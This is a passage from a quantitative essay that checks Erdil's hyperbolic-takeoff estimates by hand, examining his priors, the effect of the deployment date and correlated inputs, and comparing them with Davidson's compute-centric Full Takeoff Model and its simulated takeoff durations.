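Laboratories use the same procedure to estimate the uncertainty in a measurement. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the international legal metrology body, notes that the error in a sampled average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws.

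Erdil's sampling gives a 25th percentile of about one month, a median of about three months and a 75th percentile of about one year.

### Checking the quartiles by hand

The median inputs give x(0) = e^(4.5 − 2.7) = e^1.8, or about 6. With B at 0.5 and r at 3:

t_s = 6.05^(-0.5) / (0.5 × 3) ≈ 0.27 years, or a little over three months

That matches Erdil's median, even though middle inputs didn't give the median for the car journey. The shortcut works here because of what happens when the formula is written in logarithms:

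log t_s = −log B − log r − B log q − B log P

If B were fixed at 0.5, the right-hand side would be a constant plus three normally distributed variables. The sum would then also be normally distributed, and its median would be the value given by setting every input to its median. B varies so little that this is still approximately true.

To find the width of the bell curve, each input's standard deviation is multiplied by how strongly log t_s responds to that input, then squared. The sum of these squares is the curve's variance. The multiplier is 1 for r. For log P and log q it is B, or 0.5, because the formula takes roughly the square root of x(0). For B itself it is 3.8, the sum of log x(0) (1.8) and 1/B (2).

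| Input | Contribution to the variance of log t_s | Share | Effect on duration of moving the input by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.5 × 2.5)² = 1.56 | 49% | Factor of 3.5 |
| r | (1 × 1.10)² = 1.21 | 38% | Factor of 3 |
| q | (0.5 × 1.10)² = 0.30 | 9% | Factor of 1.7 |
| B | (3.8 × 0.1)² = 0.14 | 4% | Factor of 1.5 |
| Total | 3.22 | 100% | |

The standard deviation is the square root of 3.22, or 1.79. The quartiles of a bell curve are 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, which is 1.21 here, and e^1.21 is about 3.35. Dividing and multiplying the median by 3.35 gives quartiles of 1.0 and 10.9 months, so the hand calculation matches all three of Erdil's figures. It also gives a 10th percentile of about ten days and a 90th percentile of 2.7 years.

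About half the spread comes from P, more than a third from r, and less than a seventh from B and q together. B's contribution is small partly because Erdil measured r by a method that depends on B, but then sampled the two separately.

Learning P exactly would narrow the estimate less than P's 49% share of the variance suggests. If P were known to be 90, the middle half of the distribution would still run from about six weeks to nearly eight months. The width scales with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so removing about half the variance reduces the width by only 28% on a logarithmic scale.

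The growth equation is deterministic, so all of this spread comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Real research also involves luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the same equation in which improvements arrive at random moments. When the parameters are known and each improvement doubles AI's capability, the 95th percentile of the waiting time is 3.3 times the 5th. In Erdil's distribution, the 95th percentile is about 360 times the 5th (five years against five days), so adding that much luck would hardly change his percentiles.

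### A median economy 90 times the size of 2022's

P matters more than any other input, and Erdil gives no justification for its prior. He introduces all four priors only as rough statements of his beliefs.

At 3% annual growth, world product would take about 150 years to grow ninetyfold, which would put deployment around 2174. The prior's 25th percentile corresponds to 2117. By 2028, world product would be about 1.2 times its 2022 level, and the prior probability that P is that low is only 4%. Nearly all of that 4% covers worlds poorer than in 2022, so the prior probability that the world keeps growing normally and deploys AGI before the end of 2028 is well under 1%.

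This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Shortly before listing the priors, Erdil discusses AGI arriving after two to three doublings of world product, between 2060 and 2080, and says those dates are in line with the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Two to three doublings would put P between 4 and 8, which is between the 11th and 17th percentiles of his prior. He may have been describing other people's expectations rather than his own.

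Erdil may have meant what he wrote. He submitted *Hyperbolic takeoff* to an essay contest on Metaculus, along with a second essay, *Phase Transitions and AGI*, which argues for long timelines. The second essay uses Robin Hanson's three phases of steady growth: foraging, farming and industry. World product doubled 8.9 times in the first phase and 7.5 times in the second, and has doubled about ten times so far in the third. If the present phase has roughly a 10% chance of ending with each doubling, the median time until it ends is about seven more doublings, and a P of 90 corresponds to six and a half.

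The two essays don't match exactly, however. Erdil's preferred calculation in the second essay also allows for uncertainty about the 10% figure, and Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* gives its median as about ten doublings, close to the 84th percentile of the prior on P. The second essay also forecasts the end of a growth phase, which need not be the deployment of AGI. If a transition comes within the next hundred years or so, Erdil gives 65% odds that AGI is the cause. If something else caused it, AGI would probably follow soon after, in an economy that was already growing much faster. The forecast is also based on only two completed phases. Erdil never connects the essays, so the second is at best a plausible source for the prior.

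A large P also doesn't have to mean a distant date. If less capable AI raised growth to 10% a year well before AGI, world product could grow ninetyfold in 47 years. Erdil doesn't mention this possibility when he sets the prior.

Another possibility is a mix-up of units. World product in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion, so a median of 90 is close to the size of the economy at the time in trillions of dollars. Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020) asks for world output in the year of AGI deployment in the same unit. A community forecast made some time after Erdil's essay had a median of 165 and quartiles of 120 and 410.

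The spread of the prior counts against this explanation. If the prior were in trillions of dollars, AGI would have about an even chance of arriving in an economy smaller than that of 2022, and a one-in-four chance of arriving in one smaller than $17 trillion. Erdil also reran his sampling with the community's expectations for P and got takeoffs about three times as long. Longer takeoffs require a smaller P, but any sensible forecast in trillions would have exceeded 90 and made takeoffs shorter. So he seems to have had the community's figures in the right units, which makes a unit error in his own less likely.

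A subtler possibility is that doublings may have been mistaken for natural logarithms. A bell curve centred on 4.5 doublings, with a standard deviation of 2.5, would summarise the second essay reasonably well, since Erdil thinks that current evidence about AI, taken alone, favours two to five doublings, and that history favours more. But in the formula for P, 4.5 is an exponent of e, and e^4.5 is about 90, whereas 2^4.5 is about 23. No direct evidence supports this explanation either.

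| Reading of the prior on P | Median P | Date of deployment at 3% growth | t_s with the other inputs at their medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 90 | About 2174 | 3 months |
| 4.5 meant as doublings | 23 | About 2127 | 6.5 months |
| Two to three doublings, as in the essay's text | 4 to 8 | 2069 to 2092 | 11 to 15 months |
| Trillions of dollars | 0.9 | About 2022 | 2.7 years |

The literal reading is probably right, since it doesn't require assuming a mistake and the second essay roughly supports it. On that reading, the three-month median is a forecast for a world in which AGI is more than a century away, so someone who expects AGI within a decade shouldn't quote it as an estimate of how long takeoff would last.

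### Faults that more draws don't fix

Sampling each input separately assumes that the inputs are unrelated. When they are related, OIML has laboratories draw them from a joint distribution, which specifies how likely each combination of values is. Erdil's inputs are related in at least two ways.

His estimate of r rises with the B he assumes (r = 10^(3B − 1)), but independent draws will often combine a high B with a low r. If r followed this formula and still had its own factor-of-three error, B's share of the variance would rise from 4% to 27%, and the 90th percentile would rise from 2.7 to 3.8 years.

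The other link probably works in the opposite direction. If AGI takes another 150 years, that is probably because AI is hard to improve, so a large P should tend to go with a low r. Their effects partly cancel out, so a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of P and r would narrow the middle half of the distribution from 1 to 11 months to 1.3 to 8 months. Neither fault is visible in the percentiles, but a modeller can find both by asking, for each pair of inputs, whether learning one would change the estimate of the other.

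Impossible values are easier to catch, because a program can count them. In 0.7% of draws, q is above 1, which means the world spends more on AI than it produces. In about 16% of draws, q is above 20%, the most that Erdil thinks the world could effectively spend. Discarding those draws would add only about half a month to the median. P is below 1 in only 3.6% of draws, but these make up more than a fifth of the slowest tenth of takeoffs. In these draws the economy has shrunk since 2022, presumably after a catastrophe, so part of the estimated chance of a slow takeoff is actually a chance of economic collapse.

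Nearly half the draws put P above 100, which is roughly the ceiling on output implied by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for land, unless people learn to use land more efficiently. A century and a half of progress might well raise the ceiling, but these takeoffs would start at output levels where the earlier eight-month example was about to reach it. The results need checking as well as the inputs, because about 39% of the sampled takeoffs last less than two months and would end before a single two-month training run could finish.

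A negative B is the easiest problem to miss, because the formula still returns a number. The equation has no singularity in this case, but the formula gives a negative duration for t_s. A program that sorts the results will put these draws at the fast end, ahead of every real takeoff, when they belong at the slow end. Erdil's prior produces a negative B about once in 3.5 million draws. If the prior were centred on 0.3, the value suggested by returns to scale, this would happen about 13 times in 10,000. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, it would happen in more than 2% of draws.

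The mean is a poor summary of a distribution this lopsided. For Erdil's draws it would be about 16 months, which is five times the median and longer than roughly four-fifths of the draws. The slowest tenth of takeoffs would account for about 70% of that mean. The results of Davidson's model are also lopsided, but less so. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which tabulates his sampled results, gives a mean of 5.1 years from 20% to 100% automation, compared with the median of 2.9. For economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year, the mean time is 4.7 years and the median 2.4.

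Erdil's distribution has no finite mean. Li and colleagues prove for their version of the equation that if the prior on the exponent gives any weight to values around zero, the expected waiting time is infinite, even counting only the cases that reach a singularity. The exponent is in the denominator, so values just above zero produce enormous waits. In their own example, the median wait is 17.3 months and 7.4% of waits exceed ten years. The result applies to Erdil's prior too, because a bell curve for B gives some probability to values near zero. An ordinary run wouldn't reveal the problem, since B falls below 0.05 only about once in 300,000 draws and the average of 10,000 draws would look stable. With a wider prior on B, the average would jump whenever a draw landed close to zero. OIML lists a finite mean and variance among the conditions for its method, but percentiles are well defined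 without them, which is a good reason to report quartiles, as Erdil does.

Even a well-defined percentile can look more certain than it is. The random error in Erdil's median is about two days with 10,000 draws and about five hours with a million. But if he had chosen 3.5 instead of 4.5 for the log-mean of P, a difference equivalent to 34 years of ordinary growth, the median would have been two months longer. OIML advises that one or two significant digits of the uncertainty are usually enough, and that the estimate should be rounded to the same decimal place. Erdil's estimates of "around" one month, three months and one year are suitably rough. Changing each prior to one that another informed person might hold, then rerunning the calculation, would test them better than adding draws.

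## Changing the assumed deployment date

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil reran his calculation with a different prior on P, world product in the year of deployment. The new prior matched the expectations of forecasters on Metaculus, who thought AGI would come sooner, and so in a smaller economy. He left B, r and q as they were, and the sampled takeoffs became three to four times as long.

| Percentile of takeoff duration | With Erdil's own prior on P | With the community's expectations for P |
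|---|---|---|
| 25th | 1 month | 4 months |
| 50th | 3 months | 1 year |
| 75th | 1 year | 3 years |

He concluded from this that, as a general rule, the later someone expects AGI to be deployed, the faster they should expect takeoff to be, all else equal. Later models often give the opposite result. In Erdil's model, the rule follows directly from the formula, but the table overstates the effect of the date because the two priors on P differ by about 90 years of ordinary growth.

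### How the two priors on P differ

Erdil doesn't give the parameters of the second prior, but we can estimate them roughly by running the formula backwards. With the other inputs at their medians, a one-year takeoff requires a P of about 7, which the world would reach around 2086 at 3% growth. His own prior has a median of 90, which the world would reach around 2174. The second prior must also be fairly wide, because if the community's P had been a single number, the middle half of the results would have run from about five months to a little over two years, instead of from four months to three years.

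A P of 7 is higher than the community's AGI dates imply. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an essay by Marius Hobbhahn for the same contest, gives the community's median dates at the time as 2042 for an easier definition of AGI and 2057 for a harder one. At 3% growth, those dates correspond to P values of 1.8 and 2.8, for which the formula gives takeoffs of 1.9 and 1.5 years. Part of the gap probably comes from the late tail of the forecasts, since even a modest chance of AGI in the 22nd century adds some very large economies to the estimate. Faster growth before AGI could also raise P, but the community doesn't seem to have expected it. Its median date for a decade of growth averaging more than 6% a year was 2081, well after both AGI dates.

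In a later forecast, the Metaculus community's median for world output in the year of deployment was $165 trillion, which implies a still smaller P, about 1.7, and a takeoff of two years. The forecasters gave only a 2.9% chance that output would exceed $100,000 trillion, a thousand times the 2022 level, while Erdil's prior gives it a 17% chance.

Erdil used the community's view of P but his own growth equation, which the community's forecasters don't seem to share. In 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, from only 35 people, was that the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI. In Erdil's model, a one-year takeoff would have ended four years earlier. The right-hand column of the table therefore shows what Erdil's model implies for the community's economy, not the community's own forecast of takeoff.

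### Why a larger economy shortens takeoff

If the world spends the same share of its output on AI, a larger economy starts with more resources for improving AI. At Erdil's median share of 6.7%, an economy of the 2022 size spends about $6.7 trillion a year on improving AI, and one four times as large spends about $27 trillion. With B at 0.5, four times the resources produce eight times (4^1.5) as much improvement per year. But the starting level is also four times as high, so the starting growth rate only doubles, from 78% a year to 156%, and the time to the model's singularity halves.

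Separating P from the other inputs gives the general rule:

t_s = [q^(-B) / (B r)] × P^(-B)

The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on P, so duration scales with P^(-B). If B is 0.5, each doubling of world product cuts the duration by 29%, because 2^(-0.5) is about 0.71. Halving the duration requires world product to be 2^(1/B) times as large, or four times for the same B.

The table below keeps r at 3 and q at 6.7%, and gives the time from AGI deployment to the model singularity in years.

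| P | Year at 3% growth | B = 0.3 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2045 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2069 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2100 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 90 | 2174 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The larger the economy already is, the less further growth shortens the takeoff. When B is 0.5, raising P from 1 to 2 shortens the takeoff by nine months, while raising it from 10 to 90, more than three doublings, shortens it by only six and a half months.

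The starting size of the economy matters more when B is higher. If B is 0.3, each doubling of the economy cuts the takeoff's duration by 19%, and halving the duration takes an economy ten times as large. If B is 0.7, each doubling cuts the duration by 38%, and halving it takes an economy 2.7 times as large. If B were 0, the starting size would not affect the growth rate.

Holding r at 3 in every column hides how much the durations depend on B. Re-estimating r from the 2021 revenue figures for each B changes the top row to 9.4 years for B = 0.3 and nine months for B = 0.7, but the percentage saved per doubling stays the same. So an error of 0.2 in B changes the estimate by about as much as 80 or 90 years of economic growth.

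### From world product to calendar years

At 3% growth, world product doubles about every 23 years. Halving the length of takeoff requires two doublings, or a 47-year delay in deployment. A ten-year delay makes the economy 34% larger and takeoff 14% shorter, which cuts a 2.6-year takeoff by about four months, to 2.2 years.

Deploying AI later also delays the model singularity. Each year of delay shortens takeoff by roughly B times the growth rate, or 1.5%, which is about two weeks in this example, so the singularity comes eleven and a half months later.

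Faster growth makes the delay count for more. The next table gives the reduction in takeoff duration from deploying AGI ten years later.

| Annual growth of world product | B = 0.3 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| 5% | 14% | 22% | 29% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% | 49% |

A decade's delay doesn't quite halve the duration in any of these cases, even at 10% growth, which the world as a whole has never sustained.

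Metaculus community forecasts have moved a long way since Erdil wrote, so they offer a useful test of how much the assumed deployment date matters. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that in April 2022 the date for the easier definition moved six years earlier, to 2036. Under Erdil's formula, that lengthens takeoff by 9%. For the harder definition, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a move from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. That 26-year revision makes takeoff only 46% longer.

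In 2026 the Metaculus forecast for AGI under the harder definition was November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. With 3% growth and Erdil's other medians, takeoff would last 2.3 years if AGI arrived at the early end of that range and 2.1 years if it arrived at the late end. Eight and a half years of uncertainty about the date therefore changes the estimated length of takeoff by about three months. Erdil's factor-of-three uncertainty about r affects the estimate as much as 74 years of growth would.

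Metaculus forecasts of takeoff length have also moved in the direction Erdil's rule predicts. In 2022, two questions about the time from the easier kind of AGI to superintelligence had medians of 13.5 and 7.15 months. In 2026 the median was 28.1 months, and the forecast date for that kind of AGI had moved from 2042 to September 2027. But losing 15 years of growth should lengthen takeoff by only about 25%, and the forecast at least doubled. Something other than the size of the economy must account for most of the change, possibly a difference in who was forecasting.

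#### The eight-month case

Erdil's eight-month example requires resources equal to all of world product in 2022. He doubts that the world could effectively spend more than 10 to 20% of its output on improving AI, so the economy would have to be five to ten times as large as in 2022. He describes this as two to three doublings and dates it to between 2060 and 2080, which fits the pace he gives in his other Metaculus contest essay of one doubling roughly every 20 years. However, growing five to ten times larger takes slightly more than two to three doublings, and at 3% annual growth the world would reach that size between 2076 and 2100.

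He also suggests that the two corrections, for a larger economy and for a smaller share of it spent on AI, might roughly cancel, especially if AGI comes soon, leaving a takeoff of eight months to a year. But under his formula, they cancel only after decades of growth. In 2030 the economy would be only about 1.3 times its 2022 size, and spending 10 to 20% of it on AI would give a takeoff of 16 to 22 months.

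### What else changes with the date

Erdil's rule holds "all else equal", which in his model means that r and q stay the same regardless of when AGI arrives. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on why AGI is late. If governments postpone a technology that companies already know how to build, we learn little from the delay about how hard AI is to improve. Researchers might use the extra years to find better methods, which would raise r. But if AGI is late because AI is hard to improve, r should be lower.

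A small drop in r would cancel the benefit of a larger economy. Duration is inversely proportional to r, so if r is 14% lower, a ten-year delay no longer shortens takeoff. If the logarithms of P and r have a correlation of −0.5, then under Erdil's priors r falls by an average of 14% for each doubling of P, and each doubling shortens takeoff by 18% instead of 29%.

With a narrower prior on P, the same correlation can reverse Erdil's rule. The quartiles of the community's later forecast, $120 trillion and $410 trillion, correspond to a log-spread of about 0.9, compared with Erdil's 2.5. A doubling of P is much more surprising under this prior, so it goes with a much larger fall in r, about 34%. Each doubling now makes takeoff 7 or 8% longer. Under the same formula, a larger economy still shortens takeoff as much as before, but the lower r implied by later deployment now lengthens it by more.

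The share of output that goes to AI can also change much faster than output itself. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Because the formula multiplies q by P, doubling the share has the same effect as doubling the economy, which takes 23 years at 3% growth. The American figure gives only a sense of the scale of q, since much of that hardware serves customers. If the world spent 1.4% of its output on improving AI after a deployment in 2030, takeoff would last about five years, compared with 2.3 years at Erdil's median share.

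With a later date, q could be higher or lower. Investors might keep raising the share of output spent on AI for decades, which would strengthen Erdil's rule. Or the present boom might end, and if AGI arrived in 2050, the economy might be larger but spend a smaller share of its output on AI. Halving q would exactly cancel a doubling of P.

The estimate also depends on chips, because a large budget on the first day doesn't immediately buy a large stock of them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that Erdil later built with colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, includes adjustment costs, which make it increasingly expensive to expand the stock of computing hardware quickly. If four times the budget bought only twice the hardware, and hardware limited progress, each doubling of the economy would shorten takeoff by 16%. These adjustment costs apply to a sudden surge in spending.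 If chip factories had grown in step with the rest of the economy for decades, an AGI deployed late would start with proportionally more hardware, and the original 29% would be about right.

*GATE* also differs from Erdil's equation in what happens after full automation. It leaves out AI's effect on technology in general, partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, which is hard to handle in a model where people plan their spending far ahead. Models of this kind frequently predict that the growth rate levels off once machines can do everything. If it levelled off at the same value whatever the size of the economy, a larger economy would double no faster than a smaller one, and Erdil's rule would not apply.

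### When AI has already enlarged the economy

P can be large even if AI is deployed early. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, reports that *GATE* forecasts full automation in 2034, by which time world product will have grown tenfold (P = 10). At 3% annual growth, the world wouldn't reach that P until 2100. Erdil's formula gives a takeoff of 0.8 years in both cases because it doesn't include the year.

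His result therefore depends on the size of the economy, and the deployment date matters only because economies usually grow. If world product stopped growing in 2030, deploying AGI in 2100 instead of 2040 would not shorten takeoff. If a war or a pandemic shrank the economy, deploying later could slow takeoff, even with r and q unchanged.

The two economies with a P of 10 also grew in different ways. In the 2100 case, people built the larger economy from which AGI starts without AGI's help, whereas in the 2034 case most of the growth came from AI. Erdil's equation already includes this AI-driven growth, because enlarging the economy is one of the two ways AI speeds up its own improvement. Using that growth to justify a large P, and then starting the equation from that P as if takeoff had not begun, counts the same growth twice.

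The formula makes the double counting easy to see. With a starting P of 1 and Erdil's other medians, the model reaches its singularity after 2.57 years. After 1.76 years, the resources going into AI have grown tenfold and 0.81 years remain, which is exactly the duration the formula gives for a takeoff that starts with a P of 10. Both calculations describe the same curve and reach the singularity on the same day, but the second measures from a point 1.76 years later.

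*GATE*'s economy takes longer to grow tenfold because AI can do only part of the work until full automation. If that growth began in 2025, it averaged about 29% a year for nine years. Measuring the takeoff from full automation would give a duration of less than ten months and leave out nine years in which AI was already transforming the economy.

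## Replacing the single deployment date with gradual automation

AI takes over the work of improving AI one task after another, but Erdil's main calculation assumes it takes over all of it on the day people deploy AGI. A system that can only write code or lay out part of a chip already speeds up research, so part of the takeoff may be over before AGI exists. To allow for this, a modeller has to estimate how much each newly automated task adds to the speedup. Erdil does this with one extra parameter, and Davidson does it with a simulation of the whole economy.

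### Erdil's smooth transition

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil joins his pre-AGI and post-AGI equations into one:

dx/dt = r (f+x)^(ρ(1+B)) f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

As before, x is AI's yearly output and f is human spending on improving AI. The new parameter, ρ (rho), rises from 0 to 1 as AI becomes able to do more of the work. When ρ is 0, the factor containing x equals 1, so only human spending affects progress. When ρ is 1, the separate factor for human spending equals 1, and AI output can fully replace human effort. In between, a shortage of human effort slows progress, but enough AI can make up for it.

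If f stays constant, growth is hyperbolic when ρ is above 1/(1+B), which is two thirds for B = 0.5. The total f+x grows at a speed proportional to (f+x)^(ρ(1+B)), and above this threshold the exponent is greater than 1. Doubling the total then more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Below the threshold, each doubling takes longer.

| ρ | Exponent on f+x if B = 0.5 | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Type of growth |
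|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Linear |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1.41 | Slower than exponential |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.87 | Hyperbolic |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.71 | Hyperbolic |

So growth can turn hyperbolic while roughly a third of the work still depends on people. If B is 0.3, the threshold rises to 77%.

Growth can also become very fast below the threshold, because human spending will probably grow too. If f grows by 10% a year and ρ stays at 0.5, the equation implies that AI output will eventually grow by 30% a year. If ρ stays at 0.6, AI output will eventually grow by 60% a year.

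Erdil thought he had far too little data to estimate how ρ will rise, so he tried various schedules for it based on views about when AGI will arrive, along with rules for how human spending responds. For a wide range of plausible settings, the economy showed signs of AGI a year or two in advance, growing 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity in the model.

The simulations gave mixed results on Christiano's doubling test. If world product followed a hyperbolic curve with B fixed at 0.5, it would complete a four-year doubling about ten years before the singularity and a one-year doubling about two and a half years before it, so the takeoff would be slow. The one-year doubling would come first only if something steepened the curve along the way, such as a quick rise in ρ. Erdil therefore thinks Christiano is likely to be right if ρ rises slowly enough.

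His final odds were 95% that AGI greatly affects economic growth years before the singularity, 75% that world product doubles in eight years before it doubles in two, and 50% that it doubles in four years before it doubles in one. He hadn't expected the last two to differ. They probably differ because ρ is higher by the later doublings, so growth is accelerating more sharply. He doesn't give the schedules he used for ρ, so the odds are best read as his judgment after experimenting with the equation.

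### Davidson's link between compute and automation

Erdil had to guess how quickly AI would take over the work. In his Full Takeoff Model, Davidson calculates it from the amount of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so if new algorithms need half as many operations to reach the same ability, each operation counts double. The quantity is a product of three things:

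effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run

Davidson's median guess is that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He adapted this from Bio Anchors, an earlier report by Cotra that used the human brain and evolution as reference points. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 operations.

The length of takeoff depends more directly on a second guess, the ratio between the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. He reached it by weighing several kinds of evidence:

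- **Language models.** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, a ratio of about 100,000.
- **Brains.** People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. Extrapolated "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times as large would gain 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, needs 100 times the compute.
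- **Long tasks.** If AI can learn the easiest 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for the rest, the ratio is above 100,000.
- **Office work.** Automating a fifth of someone's job is awkward when all the parts depend on each other. AI that can manage it without a long reorganisation may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would make the ratio smaller.

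Under his best-guess settings, AI therefore automates 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations, 50% at about 5 × 10^33, and 100% at 10^36. Going from 50% to 100% takes a much larger increase in compute than going from 20% to 50%.

### How the feedback works

Davidson estimates that, with human investment alone, effective compute would at first grow about fivefold a year. Much of this growth would come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. Once that share can't rise further, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years.

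AI shortens this by doing some of the work. If it automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output even if AI only matches what they used to produce. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks people still do limit the gain. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI could add another factor of four, for a total gain between two and eight. The general formula for automating a share s of tasks gives a gain between 1/(1−s) and 1/(1−s)³, so automating 20% raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75% by a factor of 4 to 64.

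Erdil's equation has no such ceiling. With ρ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in f+x makes AI progress 32 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it 1,000 times as fast.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, chip research and software research. Each combines machines, human labour and AI. At every time step, the program does the following:

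1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of tasks that AI can perform, and checks that there are enough chips to run the AI.
3. It adds AI's work to human work in all three production functions.
4. It uses the results to update software, chips, world product and spending on training, then starts again.

Research gets harder as it goes on, at rates estimated from past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has produced about five doublings in operations per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about 1.25 doublings in efficiency.

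Davidson assumes that investment speeds up once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up". He doesn't model why firms invest, and he admits that his assumptions about wake-up are hacky. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt judges that Epoch AI's later *GATE* model better represents how AI earns money that firms then invest in chip factories.

The estimated length of takeoff changed several times as Davidson added detail.

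| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple division: 10,000-fold gap, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of random draws, with a smaller typical gap | 4 years |
| Same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The feedback from automation makes the largest difference, shortening takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and it starts early. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates that when AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it will be able to automate 20 to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

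### Ten thousand simulated takeoffs

Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson gave most parameters a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Each of the 10,000 draws fell between the conservative and aggressive values, with an even chance of landing on either side of the best guess.

Unlike Erdil, Davidson correlated his inputs. In a draw where spending on software research grows quickly, spending on chip research usually does too. A high compute requirement for AGI tends to go with a larger gap and slower growth in investment. He thinks he probably made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results.

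He also rejected combinations of inputs that contradicted what AI could do at the time. If a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, the program redrew every input except the AGI requirement. Draws that combined a large gap with a low AGI requirement often failed this check, because they put the 20% level within reach of existing systems. The check lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

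*Monte Carlo analysis* gives the time between several pairs of milestones, in years.

| Start and end | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| The same, for tasks in software and chip research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Powerful AI short of AGI, to AGI | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| AI multiplies cognitive output by 2, to AI multiplies it by 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
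| World product grows 5% a year, to 20% a year | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The same simulated histories give median takeoff lengths from 2.1 to 4.3 years, depending on the milestones used. The research milestones are furthest apart because AI can often automate a good deal of research before it can automate 20% of the economy, so a takeoff measured by research starts earlier.

The median date is 2038 for 20% automation and 2043 for full automation, which 89% of the draws reach before 2100. The median takeoff is only 2.9 years, shorter than the five years between those median dates. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test in 74% of the draws, whereas Erdil gave even odds.

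#### Why another median is 3.6 years

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. It uses the same milestones and likewise counts only the cases where AGI arrives before 2100. The difference must come from different inputs or a different version of the model, because with 10,000 draws the random error in the median is only about two weeks.

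The most likely source is an earlier run. According to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the report was still a draft in March 2023, three months before the date on the published summary. The summary also shows signs of more than one run, since the 90th percentile is about 11 years in its text and 12.5 years in its table.

Davidson made at least two changes that could have moved the medians. He allowed AI research to be easier to automate than other work, which shortened takeoff from about four years to three. He also included the trade-off between training a larger model and giving a smaller one more time to think, which brought his best-guess date for AGI forward by about five years. The draft that David Schneider-Joseph reviewed in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* had this trade-off switched off. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI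 says which change, if either, accounts for the 3.6 years. The 2.9-year figure is better to quote because it matches both the full table of results and the published summary.

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson tested each input by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while leaving the others alone. He ranks them by their effect on the length of takeoff:

1. The compute needed to train AGI
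2. The gap between 20% and 100% automation
3. How much research speeds up when twice as many researchers work at once
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. How much the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. How far extra thinking time can replace a larger training run

World product at deployment contributes about half the variance in Erdil's estimate. It isn't on the list because Davidson's model calculates it while running.

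Schneider-Joseph pointed out that this kind of test can mislead, because an input that has little effect when the other inputs are set to their best guesses may have a large effect when they take other values. He suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing pairs of inputs together.

### Tasks that AI can't do

When machines make some things cheap, spending shifts towards whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it could keep AI from speeding up the economy very much. Davidson says the production functions already include this effect. After AI automates a task, output of that task rises sharply and its importance falls, while the tasks that are still scarce become the bottleneck. This bottleneck causes the eightfold ceiling in the earlier example.

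Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a version of this objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They divide production in key American sectors into tasks and find that machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. The gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They argue that the tasks that remain "weak links" will restrain any growth explosion.

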